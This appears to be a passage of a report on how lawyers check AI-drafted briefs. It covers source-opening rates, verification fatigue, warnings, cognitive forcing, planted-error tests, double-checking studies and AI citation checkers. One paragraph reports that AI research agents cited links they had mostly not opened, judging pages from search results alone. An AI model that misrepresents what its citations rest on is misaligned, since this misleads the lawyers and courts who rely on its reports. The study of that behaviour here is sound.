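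The lawyers had little reason to suspect that their searches were missing most of the relevant documents. On average, 79% of the documents they received were relevant, so the searches seemed to be working. At those average rates, a search that returned 100 documents would include 79 relevant ones and miss about 316 other relevant ones.

The searches failed because people had described the same thing in different words. The lawyers wanted everything about an accident, but employees who might have been at fault had written about an "unfortunate situation" or a "difficulty". A device called "trap correction" also appeared in documents as the "wire warp", the "shunt correction system", the "Roman circle method" and the "air truck". Blair and Maron spent more than 40 hours tracing these names and stopped only because they ran out of time.

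Carelessness does not explain the result. When the lawyers unknowingly graded some documents more than once, their grades were almost perfectly consistent. When they ran five of the searches themselves, they found 15.2% of the relevant documents, not significantly more than the paralegals' 10.7%.

The computer scientist Gerard Salton objected that finding 20% was typical, and even good, for a retrieval system. He may have been right about the software, but the lawyers believed they had found at least 75%.

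The closest parallel in an AI draft is missing content. A lawyer who checks every citation and finds them all sound may feel that the research is complete, just as these lawyers did when most of their documents were relevant. The experiment gives weaker reason to doubt a lawyer who claims to have read a particular case, because it should be much easier to know whether you opened a document than whether another one exists.

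### Records of opened sources

Software can record whether someone opened a source, so researchers need not rely on people's memory. Chapekis, Lieb and colleagues (2026), in *Investigating Click Behaviors On Google Search Result Pages*, analysed the browsing of 900 US adults in March 2025. About 18% of their Google searches produced an AI Overview, Google's AI-written summary with links to sources. People clicked a cited source on about 1% of their visits to pages with an AI Overview. They clicked an ordinary search result on 8% of visits to those pages and 15% of visits to pages without one.

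The 1% is probably a slight undercount, because Chapekis and colleagues tracked only the first three cited links and only the next page each person visited. They also collected the summaries in April, so some may have differed from what people saw in March. More importantly, many Google searches have much lower stakes than a court filing, so the figure is a poor estimate for lawyers. It does show that people almost never opened the sources, even though they were one click away.

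The AI system may not have opened the source either. *Quantifying Claim Smoothing by LLM Research Agents* (2026) counted how many of the links in AI research reports the system had opened while writing them. OpenAI's Luna opened 9–19% and its Sol model 16–30%, depending on the set of questions. Anthropic's Sonnet 5 and Opus 5.5 opened at most 3.5%. The systems mostly cited pages based on what they saw in search results. These were general research tasks, and legal products may work differently, but a lawyer should not assume that the AI has read a linked case in full.

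The same count for lawyers would be the share of cited authorities that someone opened before filing. No such figures appear to have been published for Westlaw, Lexis or any other legal research tool. Burns (2026), in *No comprehensive picture of how lawyers, paralegals use AI*, reports a legal expert's similar complaint about AI use in general. Logs from one tool could also be misleading, because a lawyer might ignore the link in an AI answer and look up the case in another database, or open the link and read only the headnote.

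### Has anyone measured verification fatigue in law?

Nobody appears to have measured whether lawyers catch fewer errors as a session of checking AI drafts goes on, or after months of using a tool. Verification fatigue in law is therefore a reasonable inference from lawyers' complaints about the burden of checking and from the vigilance decrement in other kinds of work, but its size is unknown.

Document review for large lawsuits is a good place to look for better evidence, because reviewers classify documents for days on end and the software can record each decision. I know of no study that tracks their accuracy through a long session, though one may exist.

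The closest thing to a direct measurement comes from Clio, which sells legal software. Canadian Lawyer's *Many legal clients have asked artificial intelligence legal questions* reports that Clio measured people's electrical brain activity during tasks such as client intake and document summarisation. Estimated cognitive load was 25% lower among people using Clio than among those using spreadsheets and PDFs, and memory demand was 11% lower for people who reviewed documents with Clio's AI. The software may have made the same work easier, or people may have scrutinised the documents less. Neither result shows how many errors people would catch in their third hour of review.

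A law firm could measure how much its lawyers check by using three records from its own cite-checks. For one of these records, the firm has to insert known errors into the material and remove them before filing.

| Record | Sign of fatigue | Other possible causes |
|---|---|---|
| Share of cited sources opened | Falls during the session | The lawyer has come to trust the draft, or the later citations matter less |
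| Time spent on each source | Falls for opinions of similar length and difficulty | The lawyer has become faster, or has already read the opinion |
| Share of planted errors caught | Falls with position in the session | The later errors are harder |

Randomizing the order of the citations would control for differences in their importance and difficulty. A break would help separate fatigue from trust, because rest should help a tired lawyer recover but probably wouldn't change the mind of one who had decided the draft was reliable. The third record matters most, because a lawyer who opens fewer sources but catches as many errors may have learned where to look.

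Suppose lawyers catch 80% of planted errors at the start of a session and 60% at the end. The firm would need about 80 planted errors at each end of the session to have an 80% chance of detecting that decline at the 5% significance level, assuming the results are independent. It would need about 290 at each end to detect a decline from 80% to 70%. One lawyer could not provide that many results in a few briefs, but a large firm could pool results from many lawyers.

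A decline in lawyers' checking over months is harder to measure because the tool changes too. If a new model makes fewer errors, lawyers may catch a smaller share of them because errors are rarer, even if the lawyers are no more tired. A firm could reduce this problem by giving the same test drafts to lawyers who have used the tool for six months and to lawyers who have just started, ideally with the starting order chosen at random.

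## Tests of rules for one reviewer: opening sources, deciding first and planted errors

A law firm can warn its lawyers about AI errors, make them open every source, make them decide what a case holds before they see the AI's version, or test them with planted errors. Researchers have tested most of these ideas on students, online workers and machine operators, with mixed results. No published trial appears to have tested any of them on lawyers checking a brief.

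### Warnings

A warning takes almost no effort to add, since it can be one slide in a training course or one line under the chat box. It can help a lawyer who overestimates the tool, but it does little for one who is distracted, or who knows the risk and has decided that checking is not worth the time.

Researchers at Boston University warned students that ChatGPT tends to summarise academic sources inaccurately and struggles with complex mathematics, then had them use it for related tasks. Students warned about the summaries were significantly more likely to check them, according to Scientific American's *AI keeps inventing fake cases. Lawyers keep citing them*. But students rarely checked the mathematics, and the warning had no significant effect on whether they did. Some said they had trusted AI's mathematical ability from the start, and some blamed the time limit, which the researchers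 had set to imitate real deadlines.

The result for summaries is mildly encouraging for law firms, because comparing a summary with its source is much like comparing a brief with a case. However, reviewers who check more often may not catch more errors, and a lawyer with a filing deadline faces the same time pressure as those students.

In *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors*, Blanchard, Garvey and O'Laughlin (2026) reviewed experiments on whether people notice AI errors and found that general warnings had the weakest and most mixed effects. In one experiment, the standard notice that ChatGPT can make mistakes did not change how much medical students followed its diagnostic advice.

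Knor, Reiss and colleagues, in *Determinants of Verification Behavior in Generative Search* (2026), asked 1,417 people in Germany which AI answers about the 2024 European elections they would verify. Neither a disclaimer nor a list of sources made people more likely to say they would check an answer, and highly credible sources made them less likely to. They mainly wanted to check answers they already doubted. These were stated intentions about political questions, but AI legal drafts also cite many highly credible sources, such as state supreme courts, which may make lawyers less inclined to check them.

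Some warnings make people more suspicious of everything without giving them more evidence to judge by. Tulin, Pantazi and colleagues showed people videos about how ChatGPT and the image generator Midjourney can produce political disinformation. Afterwards the viewers called more news false but were no better at telling true from false. *Countering AI-generated misinformation* reports two experiments with 1,223 people, in which a warning given in advance lowered their trust in AI text generally but did not significantly reduce the influence of a misleading article they then read.

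Telling people where a tool fails looks more promising. Blanchard and colleagues cite an experiment, covering three kinds of task, in which describing the AI's failures helped people catch errors and rely on it more appropriately. Lawyers might be told, for example, that a tool often puts its own paraphrases in quotation marks, so they would know to check the quotations.

But people may also rely on a specific cue instead of checking. In *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal*, Villavicencio, Pan and Wang (2026) gave 192 people eight hard medical questions with AI answers, half of them wrong. People who saw how uncertain the AI was about each step of its reasoning checked less through web searches and the links provided. People who saw uncertain words highlighted agreed with the AI more. Neither display reliably improved accuracy. Similarly, if a tool highlights three doubtful citations in a brief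 with 40, a lawyer might not open the other 37.

### Making the reviewer open every source

Under a source-opening requirement, software lists the citations in a draft and links each one to the authority. It does not release the draft until the reviewer has opened every authority, and it records who opened each one and for how long. This should reduce the number of errors that reviewers miss because they are distracted or choose to skip the check. An invented case should also become obvious, because the reviewer will find nothing to open.

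The closest test is Liao and Sundar's *Chat but Verify*, an online experiment in which 477 people used an AI assistant that gave them misinformation. Each group had either no means of verifying it, a cue suggesting that they verify it, an optional verification step or a compulsory one. Acting on the verification feature made the misinformation less credible to participants. It might also have made them doubt accurate answers, but the experiment was poorly suited to testing this because the assistant gave misinformation.

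Requiring reviewers to open sources may help only modestly. In the experiment by Kim and colleagues, people who chose to open a source still answered wrongly most of the time when the AI was wrong. A requirement would also cover people who would not have chosen to open the source, and they would probably read it less carefully.

The obvious way to get around the rule is to click all forty links in two minutes and read nothing. A minimum viewing time does not solve this, because a lawyer can leave the opinion on the screen and answer email. No software can ensure that a lawyer who opens a source also reads it.

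The objection is correct but does not make the rule useless. In most of the documented failures in the four court cases described earlier, the lawyers had not checked the citations at all, and a requirement to open the sources would have interrupted them. A supervisor can also use the log to catch crude evasion, such as a lawyer opening forty opinions in two minutes without reading them, which a signed certificate would not reveal.

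The rule should work better if opening the source also makes checking easier. *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (2022) treats over-reliance as partly the result of people weighing effort against benefit. Across its five studies with 731 people, explanations reduced over-reliance only when checking the AI took less effort than doing the task alone, according to *AI Watchdog* (2026). For a cite-check, this favours links straight to the cited page. Highlighting a passage there would save more time, as it did in the Los Angeles debt-collection experiment, but the reviewer may then miss an unhighlighted paragraph that limits the holding.

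### Hyperlinks and copies filed with the court

A court could require a similar step from everyone who files a brief. In *Preventing Fabricated AI Legal Authorities* (National Law Review, 2025), the lawyer Oliver Roberts proposed that every citation in an electronic filing link to an official source or a reputable legal database. He argues that certificates of AI use mostly repeat what Rule 11 already requires and "change paperwork, not practice". Adding a link, by contrast, makes the lawyer look for the case before filing.

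The proposal exempts people representing themselves, unless a judge orders otherwise. It also lets lawyers certify that an authority is not available electronically or that compliance would be an undue burden. New York's Commercial Division set a partial precedent in 2020, when it began requiring links to documents on its own docket and allowing judges to require links to legal authorities.

Reports that Illinois has adopted the rule appear to be wrong. eDiscovery Today's *Will Requiring Mandatory Hyperlinks to Curb Fake AI Legal Cases* quotes a Project Counsel Media writer who said that Illinois "will be the first court system to formalize" it. But Law360's *Attys Split Over Mandatory Hyperlinks To Curb Fake AI Cases* describes the proposal as not formally implemented. Illinois Courts' *Orders and Announcements*, which lists the court's orders from March to November 2026, has no entry that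 mentions hyperlinks.

The Illinois Supreme Court's amendment of Rule 9, on electronic filing, on 29 May 2026 could have caused confusion. The proposals its rules committee heard in April included a change to Rule 9, but the committee's notice appears to describe a provision that treats filing with one's own login as a signature. The court's AI policy relies on the existing rules of professional conduct. A standing order in Madison County, Illinois, makes lawyers responsible for the accuracy of what they file, and Libbra and Shoaff mention no duty to add links when they describe the order in *Fake Law, Real Trouble*.

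The strongest objection to the rule is that a link can work even when the case does not support the point. Roberts accepts this but argues that the rule would deal with the most common fault, citations to law that does not exist. That may no longer be the most common fault. In *Scott v. Illinois Human Rights Commission* (2026), an Illinois appeal court fined a lawyer $15,000 for two briefs with ten AI errors. The Appellate Lawyers Association lists only one non-existent case among them, along with four instances of fabricated statutory language, three false quotations from real cases, and two real authorities cited for propositions they did not support.

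A missing link would have exposed one of the ten. A reviewer could have found seven more by following the links and comparing the quoted words with the source. Finding the last two required reading the authority and thinking about what it decided.

Libbra and Shoaff describe an even clearer example. Lawyers for the Chicago Housing Authority had cited an invented case, *Mack v. Anderson*, and their opponents moved for sanctions. The motion quoted *In re Smith*, a decision the opponents had found by asking ChatGPT for quotations about candour. The quotation does not appear in the opinion, but a link to the opinion would still have satisfied the hyperlink rule.

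Lawyers could also satisfy the rule without looking at anything. Tyler Maulsby, a legal ethics specialist, told Law360 that AI tools can invent web addresses, and that leading legal AI products already supply links that lawyers fail to check. Software that generates links from volume and page numbers might hide an error. In the example from Liu and colleagues, a link generated from 995 F.2d 348 would lead to *Malcolm v. National Gypsum*, although the brief called the case *In re Grand Jury Subpoenas*.

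Maulsby also worries about the burden on small firms. Daniel Ho of Stanford points out that many links would lead to expensive databases that other people can't open. Filing a copy of every cited case would avoid this access problem. Many courts already require copies of unreported decisions, but copies of every case would be bulky. If the average opinion were 15 pages long, a brief citing forty cases would need 600 pages of attachments.

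Filing copies of the cited cases doesn't prove that a lawyer checked them either. In *Mata v. Avianca*, the judge ordered the lawyers to produce the cases they had cited, and they filed opinions that ChatGPT had written. A rule requiring copies would need to specify that they come from an official source or a recognised database. The rule would be more useful if it also required the lawyer to mark the lines that support each point, because someone would have to find those lines.

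### Writing down the holding before seeing the draft's version

A firm could hide the draft's description of a case until the reviewer has read the case. The software would show the citation and a neutral question, such as "What does *Blackwell v. Eskin* require a defamation plaintiff to show about the words complained of?" The reviewer would open the opinion, paste in the passage that answers the question and write the holding in one sentence. The software would then reveal the draft's description, and the reviewer would decide whether it agrees with the holding they wrote.

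Showing the lawyer only the question addresses a weakness of the simpler rule. A lawyer who has already read the draft may open *Blackwell v. Eskin* expecting to find its supposed holding and settle for a passage that sounds close. With only the question, the lawyer would find nothing to paste, because the opinion does not discuss the point. Software could easily check that the pasted words come from the opinion.

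Neutral questions are difficult to write. "Where does the court hold that plaintiffs must identify the exact words?" gives away the draft's answer, while "What is this case about?" could lead the reviewer to spend half an hour summarising an irrelevant issue. Whoever writes the questions must also understand the argument, so the firm needs either a second person or another AI system, which could introduce its own mistakes.

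Reviewers could evade the step by pasting a database editor's summary, choosing any passage with the right keywords or asking a chatbot for the holding. Software could reject the summary by accepting only text from the opinion itself, but would have trouble detecting a chatbot's paraphrase. A supervisor could ask the reviewer to explain a few holdings aloud.

A similar step could help lawyers notice missing content. Before reading the draft, the lawyer would write down the authorities and facts they expect a good brief to include, then compare the list with the draft. This would work best for lawyers who know the area well and would do little for someone who has never heard of the controlling case.

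### Does deciding first work?

Cognitive forcing means making people think before they accept an AI's answer. Buçinca and colleagues tested it in *To Trust or to Think* (2021), before chatbots became common. In the study, 199 online participants looked at pictures of meals, picked the ingredient highest in carbohydrates and chose a replacement with a similar flavour. A simulated AI suggested answers and was right 75% of the time. Some participants saw its suggestion and explanation immediately. Others had to make their own choice first, wait for the suggestion or click to request it.

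| | No AI | Suggestion shown at once | Suggestion with a forcing step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Picked the right ingredient, all questions | 42% | 56% | 57% |
| Picked the right ingredient when the AI was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| Followed the AI when it was wrong | – | 64% | 48% |

Forcing clearly helped when the AI was wrong, but those participants still did much worse than people who had no AI. It made almost no difference to overall accuracy. Judging from the averages, when the AI was correct, participants seem to have picked the right ingredient slightly less often with forcing (about 67% of the time) than without it (about 72%). Forcing is hardly worthwhile if all mistakes matter equally, but it could be for a lawyer, who loses far more from a missed error than from a needless check.

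Participants rated the forcing designs as more complex (2.95 out of 5, compared with 2.64), but they were only slightly less willing to use the system often (3.62 compared with 3.78), and that difference was not statistically significant. More worryingly, the more participants liked and trusted a design, the worse they tended to do when the AI was wrong. A firm that chooses its review software by asking lawyers which version they prefer may therefore choose badly.

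The benefits were also uneven. Participants who enjoy demanding thought, a trait psychologists call need for cognition, improved significantly on the whole task, which included finding the best replacement. When the AI was wrong, their success rate rose from 2% to 11%. The other participants' rate rose from 3% to 6%, an increase that could be due to chance. Both groups improved by a similar amount at picking the right ingredient to replace. If lawyers are similar, forcing may help most of them spot a bad citation but help fewer find the right authority to replace it.

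Later results are weaker. *AI Watchdog* cites an experiment with 373 participants in which three forcing steps failed to reduce bias from AI recommendations about the risk of violence by psychiatric patients. The steps did particularly little for people low in need for cognition. One possible reason is that forcing people to form their own view helps little if they have no good basis for one. A lawyer with the court opinion open has a much better basis.

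In *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans*, Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues (2026) tested cognitive forcing on longer AI writing. Their 214 participants reviewed five drafts and the plans GPT-4o had followed to write them. Three of the five each contained one deliberate error, such as a missing or illogical step. One group had to identify the assumptions behind the plan, another had to consider what would happen if a step changed, a third did both and a fourth did neither.

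People who examined assumptions accepted the fewest faulty drafts, and Ghosh and colleagues recommend that design. But it was significantly better only than the "what if" questions, and none of the three designs was significantly better than having no forcing step. In the adjusted analysis, examining assumptions was associated with less than half the odds of an accurate judgement compared with no forcing, which makes the recommendation look even weaker. Ghosh and colleagues describe the two analyses as consistent, so one of them may contain a reporting error. Participants considered the "what if" questions more helpful.

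A generic form question such as "What assumptions does this draft make?" is therefore hard to justify for a cite-check. Writing the holding first is easier to justify because it makes the reviewer consult the one document that can settle the question. This argument is based on how the check works, and a trial with lawyers could prove it wrong.

### Planted errors

An AI draft with few errors gives a reviewer little practice at finding them. A firm could plant errors in the draft, record which ones the reviewer catches and reveal them all afterwards. This gives lawyers more errors to find and immediate feedback, both of which they usually lack, and lets the firm measure their detection rate.

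Airports use planted items in a method called threat-image projection. The software adds a picture of a weapon or other banned item to the X-ray of a real bag, then tells the screener that the item was fictional. The method depends on planted items being hard to distinguish from real ones, and the same would be true of errors planted in legal drafts. If every planted error were an invented case, lawyers would learn to search for case names and might pay less attention to misgrounded citations.

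The signal-detection model used earlier gives a rough estimate of the possible gain. If a colleague falsifies four of the sound citations in a 40-citation draft where 2% are already false, the share of false citations rises to about 12%. A reviewer who reads only the draft, with *d′* = 2 and equal costs for both mistakes, should then catch 50% of the false citations instead of 17%, with fewer than one false alarm per draft. Real reviewers probably adjust less than this, and their false alarms may also rise, as they did when Wolfe and others tested bursts of frequent targets.

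Planting errors only during training would be safer. Bahner, Hüper and Manzey tested that approach in *Misuse of automated decision aids* (2008), with 24 people running a simulated industrial process with an automated aid that diagnosed faults. Some participants experienced the aid's failures during training. Those participants later checked more of the information needed to verify its advice, but still not always enough. The experiment was small and measured behaviour soon after training, so it can't show whether one bad experience with an AI draft would keep a lawyer careful for a year.

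The danger in law is obvious. A planted error that reaches a court would be a false statement that the firm wrote deliberately, and "we were testing our associate" would be a terrible explanation. A safe procedure would keep the test away from the document that the firm will file:

1. A colleague locks the real draft and makes a separate copy marked as a test on every page.
2. The colleague alters a few citations in the copy and keeps a list of the original and altered words.
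3. The reviewer marks problems in the copy but cannot edit the real draft.
4. The colleague reveals the planted errors and transfers only the genuine corrections to the real draft.
5. Before filing, software compares the final brief with the list and blocks it if any altered words remain.

The fourth step matters most because the reviewer may have found real errors too. A firm should skip planting errors when a deadline is close, since a rushed transfer could go wrong. Using old briefs that the firm has already checked avoids the risk of filing a planted error, but lawyers may take them less seriously.

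Planting errors takes time, because someone has to write believable ones and the reviewer has to investigate them. Reviewers can get round the test by warning each other, or by finding the expected four errors and then relaxing. Varying the number of errors, and sometimes planting none, should make relaxing after four less useful. Punishing people for missed errors would encourage them to warn each other, so firms would probably learn more by using the results to improve their review process.

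### Shorter sessions, breaks and a different order

The least intrusive design changes only the timing and order of the lawyer's checks. For example, the lawyer might check forty citations in four sets of ten, with breaks between them, instead of in one sitting. This addresses fading alertness, which is probably a minor cause of missed errors in a cite-check.

The earlier evidence for breaks came mainly from laboratory monitoring, but airport records also suggest that long sessions can reduce accuracy. *When and Why Threats Go Undetected* (Meuter and Lacherez, 2016) used four months of results from fictional threats to measure baggage screeners' accuracy. Longer shifts with many bags per minute led to more misses, and accuracy began to decline within the first ten minutes of these shifts. There is no reason to copy a ten-minute limit for lawyers, who can take longer over a difficult opinion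 more easily than a screener facing a queue can take longer over a bag.

Breaks are easy to fit in if the firm has a few days and may be impossible if it has a few hours. The easiest way to defeat the rule is to postpone the later sets until the night before filing. A separate internal deadline for each set would help, as long as nobody changes a citation after its set has passed.

Order also matters because a reviewer who checks citations in the order of the brief is following its argument, and may have been persuaded by it by page ten. Taking the citations out of order could make each one easier to judge separately, but a misgrounded citation often looks wrong only in context. A reasonable compromise is to check the authorities the argument most depends on first, while the reviewer is fresh, and the rest in random order, with the surrounding paragraph visible. Nobody seems to have tested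 this on briefs, though trying it would take little effort.

### A 40-citation brief under two designs

The two main designs differ most in how long they take and how well they expose misgrounded citations. Suppose a firm reviews 100 briefs with 40 citations each, and 2% of the citations, or 80, are false. Of these, 20 are invented cases, 20 are false quotations and 40 are misgrounded. One group of lawyers must open every source, while the other must paste the supporting passage and write the holding before seeing the draft's version.

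| | Open every source | Paste the passage and write the holding first |
|---|---|---|
| Minutes per citation (assumed) | 2 | 8 |
| Invented cases caught (assumed) | 100% | 100% |
| False quotations caught (assumed) | 50% | 95% |
| Misgrounded citations caught (assumed) | 30% | 75% |
| Minutes per brief (calculated) | 80 | 320 |
| False citations missed per 100 briefs (calculated) | 38 | 11 |
| Average missed per brief (calculated) | 0.38 | 0.11 |

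The reviewer in the earlier model who reads only the draft and catches 17% would miss 66 of the 80. Opening every source takes 80 minutes and removes a large share of those misses, mostly by exposing invented cases.

The stricter design takes four more hours per brief and catches 27 more false citations per 100 briefs, which is about 15 hours for each additional error caught. At an assumed $300 an hour, the extra work is worth its cost if a missed error costs the client and the firm more than about $4,400 on average. A missed error could easily cost that much in a large commercial case, but in a small debt claim the extra work might cost more than the amount in dispute.

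The answer depends heavily on the 75% figure. If the stricter design caught only half of the misgrounded citations, it would miss 21 false citations per 100 briefs instead of 11, and each additional error caught would take about 24 hours. The calculation also leaves out missing content, which neither design would find.

A firm could use the stricter design for the ten citations that matter most and require lawyers only to open the other thirty. Reviewing a brief would then take 140 minutes. If errors were spread evenly, about 31 per 100 briefs would still get through, but fewer of them would be in the authorities the argument depends on. Errors may not be spread evenly, because a model is probably more reliable on a famous controlling case than on an obscure one in a string citation. The firm could plant errors in both groups to measure its own detection rates and use them in place of the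 assumed ones.

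## Tests of a second review by a colleague, an opponent or a machine

A second reviewer is the obvious remedy when the first one misses errors. Suppose 100 briefs contain 80 false citations in total, and an associate catches 80% of them, leaving 16. If a colleague then catches 80% of those 16, about three remain (4% of the original 80). If the colleague catches only 40% of them, about ten remain (12%).

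The better case requires the colleague to be as likely to catch an error the associate missed as any other error. This is doubtful in practice for several reasons.

### Why two people miss the same error

Two reviewers who work separately can still miss the same errors, because some errors are harder to find than others. Suppose that 75 of every 100 errors are invented cases, which every reviewer catches, and 25 are misgrounded citations, of which any reviewer catches a fifth. Each reviewer then catches 80 errors (75 + 5). Both reviewers miss 64% of the misgrounded citations, or 16 errors, so the second review catches only four that the first missed. If each reviewer still caught 80% but all errors were equally hard to find, both would miss four errors instead of 16.

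A different method of review would help more than a second reviewer using the same method. If the colleague read the cited opinions closely enough to catch 75% of the misgrounded citations, only five errors would remain.

Reviewers also influence each other. Both read the same polished argument, and the associate's approval suggests to the colleague that the draft is sound. Each may also check less carefully because the other is checking too. If the associate relaxes and catches only 60% of the errors, and the colleague catches 40% of the rest, 24% get through, which is more than one careful reviewer would miss. In the State Farm case, nobody did the cite-check, and lawyers at both firms assumed that someone else had.

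A firm can use a method that ecologists use for counting animals to estimate how many errors two reviewers have missed. Suppose an associate finds eight false citations in a month of briefs. A colleague, working independently, also finds eight, including six of the associate's. Because the colleague found 75% of the associate's errors, the colleague's eight are probably about 75% of the total. That makes the total about 10.7, of which the two have found ten. The method needs no planted errors, but the estimate is too low if both reviewers tend to overlook the same kind of error.

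### Two students in a cockpit

Adding a second student to a simulated cockpit did not significantly reduce errors in *Automation bias and errors* (Skitka and colleagues, 2000), which compared 48 students flying alone with 48 pairs. On average, participants missed 1.85 of the six unannounced events and followed 3.25 of the six wrong instructions.

If the partners' misses had been independent and the six events equally hard, a pair should have missed only about 0.6 events on average. The experiment was probably large enough to detect an improvement that big, but it could have failed to detect a small one.

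However, the partners did not do two separate checks. According to Skitka's full report, the pilot steered and pressed all the buttons, while the co-pilot watched for problems and worked through 75 multiplication questions. The co-pilot's task was more like glancing over a brief while answering email than doing a second cite-check. A parallel study found that automation bias persisted in two-person crews of professional pilots, but it had no solo pilots for comparison, so it is weak evidence on whether a colleague helps.

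One possible explanation is social loafing, the tendency to put less effort into a task when others share it. Skitka cites an experiment on detecting brief flashes on a screen, in which people working in groups of three made more than twice as many errors as people working alone.

### Two nurses and a dose of medicine

Hospitals have tested second checks far more than law firms have. Many require two nurses to check a medicine before a patient receives it. The check is independent if each nurse separately compares the dose with the original order. It is primed if one nurse passes on information that may influence the other, for example by reading out the dose and asking for confirmation.

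In *Associations between double-checking and medication administration errors*, Westbrook, Li, Raban and colleagues (2021) watched 298 nurses give 5,140 doses in a children's hospital. Policy required a double-check for 3,563 of the doses. Of these, 36 (1.0%) received an independent double-check and 3,296 (92.5%) a primed one. Where the policy applied, the odds of an error were 11% lower with a double-check, but the difference was not statistically significant. Plausible values ranged from 35% lower to 21% higher, so a useful benefit remains possible.

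Nurses also double-checked 416 doses when they did not have to, and the odds of an error were 29% lower for those doses. They may have checked more seriously because they wanted to know the answer. Or the nurses who volunteered for extra checks may have been more careful in general, since nobody assigned the checks at random.

People can therefore follow a checking policy almost perfectly while almost never checking independently. *Understanding the informal aspects of medication processes to maintain patient safety*, an observational study of children's wards, called the primed checks "performative at best". One nurse said a repeated dose needed no full check because "it was right on Wednesday, it's still right today". Lawyers could easily reason the same way about a paragraph copied from last month's brief.

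*Is independent double checking superior to single checking*, a randomised trial published in March 2026, measured the effect of a second check made independently of the first. Eighty-two nurses from two children's hospitals prepared medicines in two-hour simulations, sometimes checking alone and sometimes in independent pairs. Errors planted in the tasks gave them 640 opportunities to detect one. The middle column below, calculated from the single-check rates, shows what pairs would have caught if each nurse's misses had been independent of the other's.

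| Nurses | Caught by one nurse | Expected from two independent nurses | Caught by two nurses |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 66.3% | 88.6% | 77.7% |
| Under five years' experience | 73.0% | 92.7% | 67.0% |
| More experienced | 63.2% | 86.5% | 82.5% |

Overall, adding a second nurse improved detection by about half as much as would be expected if the two checks were independent. Experienced nurses came close to the full improvement. Early-career nurses gained nothing, apparently because of social loafing. Their detection rate was 26% higher when they checked alone than when they went first in a pair, so knowing that someone else would check seems to have cancelled out the benefit of the second check.

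Law firms usually give cite-checks to their most junior people. If a firm tells two junior associates that each will catch what the other misses, both may review less carefully. The firm could instead give the draft to a second reviewer without telling the first, though this would be hard to keep secret for long. It could also record the errors each person catches separately, which would make it harder for either to leave the work to the other.

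Other studies also give only modest support for double-checking. Douglass, Elder, Watson and colleagues (2018), in *A randomized controlled trial on the effect of a double check*, found that pairs of nurses detected more errors than single nurses but still missed many. *Effectiveness of double checking to reduce medication administration errors* found only 13 studies, and their quality varied widely. Hospital + Healthcare's *Outdated, overused and ineffective* describes the removal of mandatory double-checks for high-risk medicines. Monitoring of 4,417 children over 40 months found no increase in errors, deaths or length of stay, although deaths are too rare for a small effect to show.

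The time cost is substantial too. Westbrook and colleagues measured an average of 6.4 minutes per double-check, or 107 hours per thousand doses.

A dose is much easier to check than a legal argument. A nurse compares a few details, such as the drug, the amount and the patient, with the order. Pfeiffer (2020) defines a check as a comparison of information from two or more different sources, and distinguishes it from the critical thinking needed to notice that the prescription itself is wrong. By that definition, a partner who rereads a brief and sees the associate's ticks in the margin has not checked it. Comparing a quotation with the opinion would count as a check, but noticing that the brief relies on the wrong line of cases requires critical thinking, and the nursing evidence is much less informative about that.

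### A reviewer who tries to prove the draft wrong

In an adversarial second review, the firm asks a reviewer to attack the draft as an opponent would. This instruction, like a warning, may only make the reviewer more suspicious of every citation, unless it also leads them to read the sources.

Opposing lawyers in real cases have caught some errors and missed others. Boies Schiller Flexner found the errors that Sullivan & Cromwell's own review had missed, and the opposing lawyers in *Leiske* objected twice to the false descriptions. In *Noland*, however, the other side did not alert the court to the false quotations. Verma (2026) notes in *Is this Citation on Point?* that they seem to have learned of the problem only when the court raised it, and the court refused to award them sanctions partly for that reason. According to Black, in *Fighting Hallucinations*, an appellate judge in *Landberg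 v. City of New York* criticised the opposing lawyer for not reporting incorrect citations that reading the cases would have exposed.

These cases don't provide a detection rate for opponents, but they show that a strong motive to find fault is not enough to ensure that they catch a fake case. A lawyer writing a reply brief can argue against one for pages without looking it up.

Stricter instructions can help AI reviewers catch more citation errors, but they can also increase false alarms. Verma took genuine citations from court opinions and briefs, altered some of them, and gave models the paragraph along with the text of the cited page or case. A second version of the prompt told the models to confirm that quoted words appeared on the page and that the page supported the specific claim, and it included an example of a wrong page. On court opinions, the stricter prompt raised detection of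 wrong page numbers by 10 to 28 percentage points and false alarms by 1 to 25 points, depending on the model.

Verma's conclusion that the models became more sceptical overall without becoming more selective is a little too harsh, because Claude Opus 4.6 did become more selective. It caught 51.5% of wrong pages, up from 36.5%, while its false alarms rose only from 4.1% to 5.1%, so its sensitivity, *d′*, rose from about 1.4 to 1.7. Gemini 2.5 Flash became worse at telling wrong pages from valid citations. Its *d′* fell from about 1.4 to 1.1 because its false alarms tripled to 36.4%. These *d′* figures are rough, since the false-alarm rates also cover valid citations without a page reference.

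Asking an AI reviewer to reconsider can also introduce errors. *Trusting the Tool* (Liu and Gao, 2026) describes a small preliminary test in which a model judged whether pieces of software contained a security flaw. When the researchers asked it to revisit its verdicts in light of its concerns, it changed seven, and five of those changes turned a correct verdict into a false alarm.

A firm could improve adversarial review by giving the reviewer a list of the brief's propositions, each with its citation, before they read the argument. For each proposition, the reviewer would copy out the lines that support or contradict it. Requiring quotations makes it harder to object for the sake of objecting, and the list hides both the persuasive prose and the associate's approval. *Nurses' Adherence to Double‐Checking* recommends the same approach in hospitals, where the second nurse should work from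 the original order and look at the first nurse's check only afterwards.

The list leaves out context, so the reviewer still has to read the brief afterwards. A case may support a sentence read in isolation but not when the sentence is applied to the facts in the brief.

A reviewer acting as an opponent is probably most useful for finding what a draft omits, because they look for any authority that would defeat its argument instead of starting from its citations, as a cite-check does. The reviewer could receive only the facts and the legal question, spend an hour finding the strongest contrary cases, and then check whether the brief addresses them. This requires a skilled researcher and repeats some of the work the AI tool was supposed to save. There appears to be no trial of this method with lawyers, so the case for it rests on reasoning about the task.

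### What AI citation checkers catch

Liu and colleagues built the largest public test of AI citation checkers, with 1,300 excerpts containing 4,499 citations, of which 1,107 had a fault. They took 1,000 excerpts from appellate briefs filed before 2022 and altered half of them. The other 300 were statements of a case's holding written by language models. The researchers had five models each look for faults in 390 of the excerpts, both from memory and as agents that could search the web and a case-law database.

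GPT-5 was best at finding faults, catching 58.2% from memory and 84.4% as an agent. A slightly larger share of its flags were correct when it could search, so access to the opinions helped it tell real faults from false ones, as it did for human reviewers, and did not just lead it to flag more. Earlier results, in a blog post by Liu and colleagues, showed the agent catching 82.8% of faults overall but only 18.2% of wrong page numbers. The current paper reports 52.8% for wrong page numbers.

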